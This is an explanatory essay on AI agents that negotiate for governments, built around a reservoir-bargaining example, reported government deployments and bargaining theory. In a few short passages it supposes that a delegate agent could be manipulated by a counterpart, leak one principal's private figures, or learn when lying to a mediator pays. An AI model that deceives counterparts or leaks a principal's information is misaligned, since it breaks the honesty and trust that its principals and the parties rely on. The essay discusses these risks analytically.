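# AI agents that negotiate and coordinate for governments and public agencies

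## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a government?

Ministries negotiate with each other over budgets and data, regional governments over roads and rivers, and states over territory, trade and rules. Officials exchange figures, test proposals, draft terms and then check whether the other side does what it agreed to. AI agents could take over parts of this work. These programs use the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but they can take actions as well as write text.

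Research on the subject is young. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of papers from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 on evaluating AI in foreign policy. Most claims about AI agents in talks between governments therefore have to rest on related evidence from bargaining theory, experiments with negotiating software, simulated crises, and the law on who may commit a state.

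### Agents, principals and mandates

A language model on its own produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when engineers wrap it in software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool (a search, a calculation, a message to someone else), observes the result, and plans again, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, does not count a system as an agent without this loop. The software can also hold an action back until a person approves it. The framework uses words such as "plan" and "negotiate" for outputs that would count as planning or negotiating if a person had produced them, without claiming that the system has understanding or intent.

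Computer scientists worked on automated negotiation long before language models. According to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, programmers explicitly wrote the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans, whereas a language-model agent draws most of its behaviour from training on large amounts of text. Its instructions for a particular job are also given as text. This makes the agent flexible enough to work through a draft treaty, but much harder to inspect than the older agents.

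The principal is whoever the agent acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows this to be an individual, a group or some other entity. In government it is usually an institution, meaning any public body that can be party to a bargain (a ministry, an agency, or a regional or national government), or the official who answers for it. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to disclose, offer and accept. The counterpart is the other side's AI agent or human negotiator, and an institution may not know which it is facing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system meant for dealing with people becomes a different kind of system once those people start using their own agents, because it then contains a part that someone else controls.

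### A reservoir and a summer's water

Suppose an upstream institution controls a reservoir. It prefers to hold the water through the summer and run it through turbines in winter, when electricity is expensive. A downstream institution has farmers who need the water in July. A summer release would cost the upstream institution, say, 20 million in lost winter power and would be worth 70 million to the downstream institution.

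Upstream will not accept less than 20, and downstream will not pay more than 70. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Any payment between 20 and 70 leaves both better off than no deal, and that interval is the bargaining range. At a payment of *p*, upstream gains *p* − 20 and downstream gains 70 − *p*. The two gains always add up to 50, so the payment determines only how the parties divide that total. An equal split gives each side 25, at a payment of 45. This split is a convenient benchmark, though the arithmetic does not make it the right outcome or even the likely one. An upstream agent that accepts 30, for example, secures 10 of the 50 for its principal, compared with 25 under an equal split.

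Both sides want a deal, but any gain for one on the price is a loss for the other. Hammond and colleagues call this situation mixed-motive. They distinguish it from cases where the parties' aims are completely opposed and from common-interest cases, where everyone ranks the outcomes identically. Common interest is most likely when a single principal assigns several agents to one task, and it is rare between two institutions with separate budgets.

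If the release cost the upstream side 80 instead of 20, there would be no bargaining range, so the right result would be no agreement. Scoring negotiating agents by how often they close a deal would count that result as a failure.

The example is simpler than a real negotiation. Both numbers are known here, whereas in real talks each side knows only its own and has reason to misstate it (private information). The upstream side may also doubt that it will be paid once it has released the water (a commitment problem). Price is rarely the only issue, and the parties would also have to agree on volumes, dates, what happens in a dry year and who reads the gauges. Pozniak and Sania stress that diplomacy involves a large range of possible packages and legal instruments, and they caution against treating a multiple-choice test or a single exchange as a proxy for judgement across a whole negotiation.

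### Who stands above the two sides

If both institutions belonged to one government, with an energy ministry in charge of the reservoir and an agriculture ministry that wanted the water, a cabinet or prime minister could settle the dispute by order. That possibility would affect the talks even if nobody used it. Suppose both ministries expect the cabinet to impose the release at a payment of 30, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 5 through delay and lost goodwill if the dispute goes that far. The energy ministry will then refuse anything under 25, and the agriculture ministry will refuse to pay more than 35. This narrows the range of payments both would accept from 50 to 10.

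Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argued that a division between ministries with conflicting aims can benefit the government as a whole. His example is a public enterprise overseen by two ministries. The spending ministry is lenient, but the threat that a stricter finance ministry will take control if the deficit grows keeps the enterprise's managers careful. If he is right, a pair of AI agents that quietly settled every disagreement between two ministries might remove something useful.

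In a federation, a state government might control a reservoir from which the national government wants water released. Neither can give the other orders on matters within the other's powers. But the same courts can hold both to what they signed, and money moves between their budgets every year, so whichever breaks its word has something to lose.

No higher authority settles disputes between sovereign states. Treaties and international courts bind mainly the states that have accepted them, and Pozniak and Sania point out that negotiation can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. If the upstream state takes the payment and keeps the water, the downstream state is left to protest, retaliate or refuse the next deal.

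Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents in a similar way, by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may have signed up to shared rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. These categories match cabinets, federations and sovereign states only loosely. Two states could stay sovereign but put their agents under common rules by agreeing on message formats and shared logs. Two ministries of one government could buy agents from different suppliers and discover only after something goes wrong that no rule covers both. Still, evidence about agents inside one company, where a manager can switch everything off, should apply fairly well to ministries under one cabinet but poorly to states.

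### How much the institution hands over

In any of these settings an institution can delegate a little of the work or nearly all of it.

| Degree of delegation | What the agent does | In the reservoir talks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Briefs an official, who does the talking | Downstream's agent estimates the crop losses and suggests opening at 30 |
| Exchange information | Trades facts with the counterpart but makes no offers | The two sides' agents compare forecasts of the river's flow |
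| Negotiate within a mandate | Makes and answers offers inside limits; an official approves the result | Downstream's agent may go up to 60 and brings back a draft at 48 |
| Conclude alone | Accepts terms with no further approval | Downstream's agent agrees to 48 and the deal takes effect |

Preparation can take more than one form. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people, in groups of three, traded coloured chips and could ask an AI model for help. As an "Advisor", the model proposed a move, which the player could refuse. As a "Coach", it criticised a move the player had drafted. As a "Delegate", it moved on the player's behalf. Advisor and Coach both belong in the first row of the table, and Delegate comes closest to the last, although players could decide at each turn whether to use it. The same model filled all three roles. An institution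 can therefore decide how much to delegate, in terms of who starts and who can veto, separately from which model to use.

Diplomats drew the line between negotiating and concluding long ago. American officials who want an international agreement follow the Circular 175 procedure, which dates from a departmental circular of 1955 and which the US State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) codifies. A bureau sends up a memorandum that seeks authority to negotiate, to conclude, or to do both, as *Procedure for making and ratifying international agreements* describes. When the parties are to conclude the agreement in a foreign capital, the US State Department designates the negotiators and gives them instructions. An agent's mandate is much the same kind of document, except that the human negotiator reads hers with years of knowing what the department would never stand for. (Whether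 an agent's signature could bind anyone in law is a separate matter from how much its principal lets it do.)

An agent's mandate can stop short of the reservation value. Downstream would pay up to 70, but its officials may authorise only 60, so that an agent that negotiates badly or is manipulated by the other side cannot give away the last 10. The lower limit can also delay or prevent a deal that both sides would accept. If upstream's cost had turned out to be 65, the agent would have had to break off talks or ask its officials for a wider mandate.

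### Why an institution is an awkward principal

Someone who sends an agent to buy a used car has one main aim and a price in mind, but institutions often have neither. Rainey and Jung report in *Extending goal ambiguity research in government* that scholars almost unanimously agree that public organisations have more goals than business firms, and that those goals are vaguer and conflict more.

Tirole explains why this is hard to fix. The US Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if both the pollution and the cost could be measured, a formal target would still need a weight on each, and what counts as reasonable shifts with technology, unemployment and even atmospheric conditions. The upstream figure of 20 has the same problem. Lost electricity has a market price, but a slightly higher risk of blackouts and the minister's promise to the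 town beside the dam do not, so someone must decide how much these matter before anyone can write "20" into a mandate.

Leaving out the unmeasured part does not solve the problem. Tirole argues that strong incentives on a measurable goal damage the goals that nobody can measure. If a postal service is pushed to cut costs while delivering just as fast, for example, it loses more letters. He was writing about incentives for people, so the argument applies to software only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. An agent told only to get the highest payment could accept a deal that pays 60 but sets a release schedule that empties the reservoir before a dry winter.

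Most institutions also answer to several principals. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) analysed arrangements in which principals with different objectives share one agent. For example, state and federal governments both tax incomes but may want quite different balances between equity and efficiency. The operator of the reservoir might answer to an energy ministry that would settle for 20, a finance ministry that wants 40 and dam inspectors who forbid any release before July. A human official in that position gains some room to play one principal off against another, whereas a language model simply receives contradictory text. Reid and colleagues add that developers typically train these models for one user and one context, and that the models do not reliably separate information from different principals. The agent could therefore reveal the finance ministry's private floor in a message meant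 for someone else.

Negotiators also answer to people who are not in the negotiations. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes leaders who must win ratification at home, formally or informally, as playing a domestic game and an international one at the same time. If downstream's parliament would reject any payment above 50, the bargaining range runs from 20 to 50, whatever the crops are worth. The parliament may never have voted on that limit, but experienced officials know it, as they know which concession would embarrass the minister. They leave it out of the written instructions because their colleagues know it too. An AI agent has only the instructions, the files it can access, and what it learned in training, so it may not know the limit.

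A government's position can also change during the talks. A dry spring raises the value of the water, or an election brings in a minister with other priorities. Tirole observes that public goals change over time in ways that nobody can write into a contract beforehand. A human negotiator can call home for new instructions. Bădică and colleagues explain that, short of costly retraining, a correction to a language model lasts only while it remains in the text the model is working from. When the minister changes her mind, somebody has to tell every running copy of the agent, or one of them may go on offering the old terms.

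Pozniak and Sania call defining success in foreign policy "partly a political act", and so is writing a mandate. Officials can send a trusted colleague to the talks while the energy ministry still wants 20 and the finance ministry 40, and let her use her judgment. Before they send an agent that is authorized to make offers, they have to agree on a figure, or at least decide who will choose one when the agent stops to ask.

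## Where do governments use AI agents in this work today?

There is little sign so far that governments have had to settle such a figure. The AI systems that officials describe in public help people prepare for talks, do paperwork inside one ministry, or pass requests and documents between public bodies. Much of the evidence comes from speeches and interviews, in which officials describe both what a system already does and what they hope it will do.

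### Preparing for talks

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own research agent early in 2026. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026) said he was visiting 12 countries that month, would meet hundreds of people, and needed to look up facts about them wherever he was. He assembled the agent from three existing programs: a language model, a memory system that stores connections between people, events and causes, and NanoClaw, which runs the agent in a sealed-off part of the computer. He sends it typed or spoken questions over WhatsApp, and it runs on a small, cheap computer that is at least two years old. It has also written first drafts of his speeches, including part of this one.

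Balakrishnan loads only material that is already public. He said a hacker would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits what the agent can do for a negotiator. In the reservoir talks, a tool like this could give the downstream minister everything her counterpart had said in public about electricity prices. It could not take into account that her own side would pay up to 70, or what her analysts privately believed about upstream's costs.

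He told the engineers that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability". He also said he dreamed of having the agent answer supplementary questions in Parliament one day, though he was unsure whether that would be legal.

The US State Department deployed its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. It helps staff with research and drafting, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. The department needed about a year of security work before StateChat was permitted to handle sensitive but unclassified documents, according to International Business Times UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. StateChat can now draw on internal cables, the written reports that embassies send home. The department also introduced generative AI on its classified systems in 2026, according to its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, in MeriTalk's *State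 CIO Kelly Fletcher*.

StateChat began with 150 testers and had roughly 58,000 users by April 2026. MeriTalk's *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook* puts the number above 62,000 in June. The official account, the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, also gives 62,000 and reports "98% adoption across global posts", meaning the share of embassies and other posts where people use the tool. The fund, which paid $18.2 million towards the project, puts the workforce at 80,000 and Fletcher puts it at about 100,000, so between 62 and 78 per cent of staff use StateChat.

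The figures for time saved need more caution. Users told the department that they save two hours a week on average. If all 62,000 did so every week, the total would exceed 6 million hours a year, but the fund projects nearly 2 million for 2026. Many of the 62,000 must therefore save much less than two hours a week, perhaps because they seldom open the program. In the department's survey, some users who saved no time complained that checking the answers took longer than doing the work by hand. Hours saved on drafting also don't show that anyone negotiated a better agreement. Fletcher wants AI to help with negotiating too, for example by showing diplomats which countries vote with the United States in international bodies, but she described this as an aim.

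Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy and head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, has described a use much closer to the bargaining. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes him as saying at a conference on 27 November 2026 that a person can show a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like and ask for feedback. He said the person can then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position and argue more strongly for the country's concerns.

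Dmitriev was speaking generally. *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the United States on ending the war in Ukraine. The report also mentions the 28-point American peace plan of a year earlier, to which Dmitriev reportedly contributed. Reuters reported at the time that Russians had written the document the plan was based on and passed it to American officials. This shows why help with drafting could matter, since whoever writes the text that the other side works from has some influence over where the talks begin. It is not evidence that a model had any part in the plan.

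In the reservoir talks, an official on the downstream side could paste in a draft with a payment of 45 and ask for a version that suits downstream better. The model might suggest 35, or payment only after the water has arrived. It would have no information about upstream's minimum of 20, so it might just as easily suggest terms that would end the talks. Upstream's officials could then put the new draft through their own model. This all counts as preparation as long as an official decides what to send.

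AI support for climate negotiators comes closer to an exchange of information. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met at the campus of the UN climate secretariat in Bonn and used a system that asked them structured questions, raised perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions as they worked. The delegations shared one system, and none had its own agent to deal with another delegation's agent. In feedback afterwards, 91 per cent of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination time fell by 60 per cent.

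Those numbers appear in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, an article by the people who run ComplexChaos, the startup that co-led the project. The article does not give the number of participants or compare them with negotiators who prepared without the system. It is good evidence that delegates from several governments were willing to use a common AI tool, but weak evidence that the tool helped them, let alone that it won small delegations better terms.

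During Libya's peace process in late 2020, the United Nations gathered the opinions of thousands of Libyans through a software platform called Remesh, which worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, as Karishma Vaswani recalls in a column in The Korea Herald. A mediator could use such answers to judge which terms the public might reject, but the platform did not propose terms itself.

### Agents inside one ministry

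The State Department has moved more slowly with agents than with its chatbot. On 14 April 2026 Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was "at an exploration stage". FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reports that she ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions, although staff could use them to stress-test a policy. Employees would be responsible for whatever an agent did for them, and the department wanted to be able to monitor which choices an agent made and why.

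Her main example was moving diplomats between posts. Thousands of American diplomats move every two or three years, with children who need schools and pets that need transport, and each move involves dozens of the department's computer systems. An agent could carry a case from one system to the next. This is a good first job for an agent because the steps repeat and an official can usually correct a mistake.

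The department had introduced an administrative agent called Beacon by the time Fletcher spoke to MeriTalk, ahead of the fiscal year beginning in October 2026. Beacon works inside Microsoft Teams and handles personnel matters, moves and computer support. Supervisors can approve equipment requests there without opening another program. Fletcher graded Beacon a C and promised an A-plus within three months.

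The department's cyber investigators have been stricter about testing. In FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers*, the official Ray Romano describes an agent that sorts through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, where a person takes four days. His team runs it in an isolated test environment and compares its output with analyses people have already completed, because he wants to know the error rate before using it in daily work. Negotiation agents are harder to test this way because the test needs cases with known answers. Malware analysts have plenty of these, but negotiators rarely learn what the other side would have accepted.

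The State Department's July 2026 guide for other federal agencies also describes plans for agents that work together without waiting for a request. As a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy, one agent might bring up the relevant guidance while another checks related cables and a third suggests formatting. All three would serve the same diplomat, so even if they worked perfectly, we would learn little about how agents behave when they represent parties that disagree.

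The Pentagon has reported by far the largest numbers. Staff built over 40,000 custom agents within a week after Google's design tool became available on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and have deployed more than half a million since. Both figures come from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored and that promotes its product. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official article from the Air Force's Personnel Center, reports that the platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini model and later added ChatGPT and Grok, but the agent counts still rest on the Google-sponsored page.

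Even an accurate count of agents would be a poor measure of delegation, because one employee can create several and never return to them. The figure also doesn't show how many are more than chatbots with saved instructions. Some may pass work between military commands, which compete for money and equipment but all answer to the same secretary.

### Requests and data that cross between institutions

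Estonia has gone further in linking separate public bodies. Its Bürokratt programme connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026). A citizen describes what she needs, and the system helps her find the right steps and services even if she doesn't know which office handles them. Her request can pass from one organisation to another, but the assistants do not negotiate over it. People in those organisations have to agree on which ones take part and what their assistants may do, and any hard negotiation over data or costs would be part of those discussions. The bank adds that legal frameworks for fully autonomous agents in the public sector are still evolving.

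In January 2026, the US Government Publishing Office opened its repository of federal documents to outside AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets an agent query a database without a custom-built connection. An agent working for a city or a foreign ministry could now use it to look up a federal regulation. This also crosses an institutional boundary, but it is an easy case because the documents are official publications. The office has no private information to protect and doesn't need its own agent to decide what to disclose.

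The Inter-American Development Bank also describes a harder case, but only as a possibility. An agent that renews business licences could fetch data from a registry, read inspection records, look for inconsistencies and send difficult cases to an official. If the registry and the inspectorate were separate institutions, someone would have to write a mandate for disclosure specifying which records the agent may see, for what purpose, and whether it may pass them on. The inspectorate might reasonably refuse to release notes on an unfinished investigation.

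Other governments are at an earlier stage. Singapore has announced plans to deploy agents across its public sector, as Vaswani notes. In Britain, researchers and public servants met on 1 July 2025 to discuss systems in which several agents argue or negotiate on behalf of different viewpoints or interests. The University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* lists ideas from the meeting, including simulations of future social scenarios and models of how interested parties in a political system affect one another. A ministry could use such a simulation to rehearse a negotiation, but the simulated counterpart could not commit the real one to anything, and its concessions would be guesses about what the real one would concede.

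### Making offers and closing deals

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents "to handle supplier deals at scale", according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about research on negotiating agents. The release mentions the three firms only in passing and does not specify what limits they set or whether an employee approves the terms, so it is unclear whether the agents negotiate within a mandate or conclude deals alone.

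Supplier deals are a sensible place for a large retailer to start because it makes many similar ones, mostly about money, and one bad contract costs it little. It can compare this month's prices with last month's and correct the agent's instructions. If a supplier fails to deliver, the retailer can go to court or buy elsewhere. A ministry that buys office chairs is in a similar position, so the commercial experience should carry over reasonably well. Much less of it applies to the reservoir, where the two sides may negotiate over the water once in ten years, cannot switch to another river, and have to weigh farmers' incomes against the risk of blackouts.

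None of the officials or organisations behind these accounts, the latest from November 2026, describes AI agents of two public institutions exchanging offers, let alone concluding a binding agreement. Such a case could still exist, since two local authorities could have automated a routine settlement without announcing it, and a foreign ministry would have good reason to keep a trial secret. Vaswani thinks no serious diplomat would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

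Ritualo's rule for the State Department would also forbid that, but it is less clear about smaller matters. Suppose officials authorise an agent to offer up to 60 for the water, and it offers 45. The offer could count as a foreign policy decision, or the agent could simply be carrying out a decision the officials made when they set the limit. On the second reading, a department could hand over much of its bargaining and still maintain that its agents decide nothing. If public bodies follow the companies, they will probably begin with small, repetitive bargains inside one government, such as what one office charges another for shared services, where few people would ask which reading applies.

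## Why do governments and agencies fail to reach agreements that would benefit both?

In the reservoir talks, a release that costs the upstream side 20 million is worth 70 million to the downstream side. Economists and political scientists have found several reasons why two institutions in that position can still fail to agree. AI agents could help a lot with some of these and very little with others, so it matters which one is holding up a given negotiation. For example, faster agents will do little to help if talks have stalled because both sides are bluffing.

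### When bargaining costs more than the deal is worth

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a rancher whose cattle stray and eat a neighbour's crops. He argued that if bargaining were free, the two would use the land in the same way whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage, because they could always reach that outcome by making a deal. But Coase rejected free bargaining as unrealistic, as the commentary *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* emphasises. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draft a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than the deal would gain, it makes sense to leave things as they are.

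A gain of 50 million easily covers the cost of a team of lawyers and hydrologists. But suppose the two institutions also share thirty small canals, and a better timetable for one canal would save farmers 5,000 this summer. Working it out would take an official on each side several weeks, which costs more than 5,000, so they keep the old timetable.

The work of negotiating grows quickly with the number of parties and issues. Going from two institutions to ten along the same river raises the number of pairs from one to 45. With five issues to settle and four options for each, officials could put together 1,024 different packages, but they will probably discuss only a handful.

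AI agents should help most with this kind of failure. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes automated negotiation in which each party has its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about anything it is unsure of, and works out a strategy. The delegates then communicate through a neutral mediator, a separate AI system run by a trusted third party. The mediator can receive each side's private information without passing it on, and looks for deals that all the parties would think well of. Each delegate then brings its principal a proposal and explains how hard it would be to get more.

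A system like this could plausibly compare all 1,024 packages and draft timetables for all thirty canals. It could also reopen old agreements more often. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology and society change much faster. If negotiation took little time and effort, the two institutions could revise their release dates every spring instead of keeping a ten-year-old schedule. The system would save less time if officials had to read every clause before approving it, because they would still have thirty agreements to read.

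Forethought considers the security needed for important talks impossible today, and says that keeping a delegate loyal to its principal's real interests is an unsolved problem. It suggests practising on small matters, such as the temperature of an office. By that standard, the canals would be a reasonable next step, but the reservoir would have to wait.

### When each side hides its figures

In the reservoir example so far, everyone knows both numbers. Suppose instead that only upstream knows its cost, which is either 20 or 60 depending on how badly its grid will need winter power. Only downstream knows its value, which is either 30 or 70 depending on the state of the crops. The two figures are independent and each possibility is equally likely, so there are four equally likely cases.

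| Upstream's cost | Downstream's value | Gain from a deal | Price halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| 60 | 30 | None (a deal would lose 30) | – |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 65 |

A deal is worth making in three of the four cases, and the average gain over all four is (10 + 50 + 0 + 10) ÷ 4 = 17.5.

A mediator could ask each side for its figure in confidence and set the price halfway between the two. If upstream's cost is 20 and it reports honestly, it receives 25 or 45, depending on downstream's report. It gains 5 or 25, an average of 15. If it claims a cost of 60 instead, it loses the deal when downstream reports 30 but receives 65 when downstream reports 70. It then gains 45 half the time, or 22.5 on average, so it does better by lying. A downstream institution with a value of 70 has the same reason to claim 30. If upstream's cost is 20 and downstream's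 value is 70, a deal would produce a joint gain of 50, but if both lie, the mediator sees a cost of 60 and a value of 30 and concludes that no deal is possible.

A better pricing rule cannot solve this if it must secure all three worthwhile deals and let each side stay out when it expects to lose. An upstream institution with a cost of 60 makes a deal only when downstream's value is 70, which is half the time, and it must be paid at least 60 in those deals to avoid a loss. An upstream institution with a cost of 20 could claim that its cost is 60, collect the same 60 half the time and keep 40 of it, for an average profit of 20. The scheme must therefore let it earn at least 20 on average when it reports its true cost. Since upstream's cost is 20 only half the time, the scheme must leave upstream an average profit of at least 10 overall to keep it honest.

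The same argument applies to downstream. If its value is 30, it will pay no more than 30 and makes a deal only when upstream's cost is 20, which is again half the time. If its value is 70, it could claim that its value is 30 and gain 40 half the time, so the scheme must leave it an expected gain of at least 20 for telling the truth. Because downstream has the higher value only half the time, this also averages 10. Keeping both sides honest therefore requires at least 20 on average, but the deals generate only 17.5. Unless somebody else contributes the missing 2.5, some worthwhile deals will fail.

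*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved a general version for one seller and one buyer whose private values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. No bargaining rules can secure every deal that would benefit both sides if they take part voluntarily, each does best by reporting its value honestly, and no outside money comes in. Rules under which people misstate their values do no better, because both sides could instead report their true values to a coordinator who works out what each would have done under those rules and applies the same result.

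That coordinator closely resembles Forethought's neutral mediator. The proof holds even for a mediator that keeps every secret and never makes a mistake, so better AI doesn't remove the problem. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misreporting. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, or in which the parties struggle to tell when it would. The second hope seems fragile, because a delegate trained to get the best terms for its principal may become good at spotting when lying would help.

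The theorem does not directly cover cases with only two possible values on each side. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 secures it. In the reservoir case, three combinations are worth trading, but no single price works for all of them because upstream sometimes needs at least 60 and downstream sometimes won't pay more than 30.

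The loss can be small. With the reservoir's numbers, the best voluntary scheme always makes the deal worth 50 and gives up one of the smaller deals a third of the time, for an average gain of about 16.7 out of a possible 17.5. More uncertainty increases the loss. If the value and the cost could each lie anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, Myerson and Satterthwaite's results imply that even the best rules produce a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Seven in 16 worthwhile deals then fail, though these are the least valuable ones and make up about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

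Who owns the mediator also matters. In the same example, a profit-maximizing broker who controlled the only channel would allow a deal only when the value exceeded the cost by at least 50, blocking three-quarters of the worthwhile deals. A company that charged governments a share of each agreement might have a similar incentive.

Ministries under one cabinet have options that states lack. The treasury could cover the shortfall of 2.5. The cabinet could also make participation compulsory and charge each ministry 1.25 in advance, whatever it reports. A ministry with unfavourable figures would then expect a small loss, so a sovereign state in the same position might refuse to take part.

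States could still agree on a price before either knows its figures for the year. A standing price of 25 would secure both deals in which upstream's cost is 20, for an average gain of 15, and neither state could change the price by lying. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

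Other ways to avoid this inefficiency depend on the setting. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) finds that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible if the value a party places on the good can depend on how much money it has. Large numbers of buyers and sellers also help, as in a water market with hundreds of farms, but a river with one dam doesn't have them. Adding issues to a negotiation gives the parties more to trade, but also more private information to hide. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies negotiations over two assets, where each side's private information already has three dimensions.

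### Why states can't simply tell each other

When talks fail, states may go to war, which is costly to both sides. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that understand those costs still fight. In his example, two states dispute 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each of them 20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if both feel certain of winning, each values war at 100 − 20 = 80, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

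Two governments that disagree about who would win a war could in principle compare what they know and correct the mistake, but each has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. This is Fearon's first explanation for war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about that improvement, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to succeed.

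In July 1914, German leaders discounted genuine warnings that Russia would fight. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, an announcement that has no downside for the sender does not change the risk of war, because a state that would back down has every reason to make the same announcement. An AI agent can send such a message faster and word it better, but that gives the other side no new reason to believe it.

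Governments make their warnings more believable by making sacrifices or taking risks, such as mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home. Some of these steps raise the risk of war. Techniques that let an AI agent prove a figure is correct without revealing the underlying records would be safer, where they work. Statements alone can also be believable when two sides deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. This gives ministries that meet every month an advantage over states that negotiate a river treaty once in a generation.

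Fearon notes that analysts with identical information may honestly reach different conclusions because the problem is hard, but he leaves this out of his account because it involves limits on reasoning. AI agents look more promising for resolving this kind of disagreement. If hydrologists for the upstream and downstream parties disagree about next summer's flow, the parties' agents could run both models on the same data and find the assumption that makes the forecasts differ.

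*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. If so, AI agents that reduced uncertainty might lower the risk of war even though no one could identify a specific war they had prevented.

### Promises that won't hold and prizes that won't divide

Two states that know everything about each other can still fail to agree if one of them will later have reason to break the deal. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain preventive war. In a simplified three-year version of his model, A and B divide 100 each year. If they go to war, each side loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. Each has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year A would win nine times out of ten.

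If B fights now, it can expect 130 (half of 300, minus 20). If it waits, a war next year would be worth nothing to it (a tenth of 200, minus 20), so A could demand everything in the second and third years. B therefore does better to fight now, even if A hands over all of this year's 100. Both know that an equal split every year would give each of them 150, but A can't guarantee that it will still offer 50 once it is stronger.

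Better negotiating does not solve this problem, since the agents would agree on the equal split at once and B would still have no reason to trust A to keep to it. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), software agents cooperated more when they could commit to a joint plan, which the simulation enforced once every agent had accepted it. A cabinet can similarly enforce an agreement between two ministries, but sovereign states would first have to create a way to enforce theirs. Forethought proposes, among other things, AI auditors that could check compliance without revealing one side's secrets to the other. The auditors might catch A breaking its promise, but B would still have to do something about it.

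Fearon's third explanation is that some stakes can't be divided. He finds it the least convincing, because states can usually link the dispute to another issue or add money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. An AI agent could suggest many such arrangements, including some that tired officials would overlook. For example, if two institutions both insist on chairing a river commission, the agent could suggest that they alternate each year.

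The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated on the throne, but Fearon thinks this would have broken so many conventions that it would have been unworkable in domestic politics. He suspects that domestic politics is the reason most supposedly indivisible stakes are hard to divide.

### When the deal fails at home

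A deal that suits both governments can still fail if either side's parliament rejects it. Putnam models this as a two-level game and calls the set of agreements that would pass at home a side's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. If the downstream government's parliament will accept nothing above 50 and the upstream government's will accept nothing below 55, no deal can pass both.

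Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that can't keep it because its legislature votes the agreement down. The other side may find it hard to tell which has happened. An agent could reduce the risk of a failed vote by checking each proposed package against what is known about the legislature, if officials tell it about the limits they don't normally write down.

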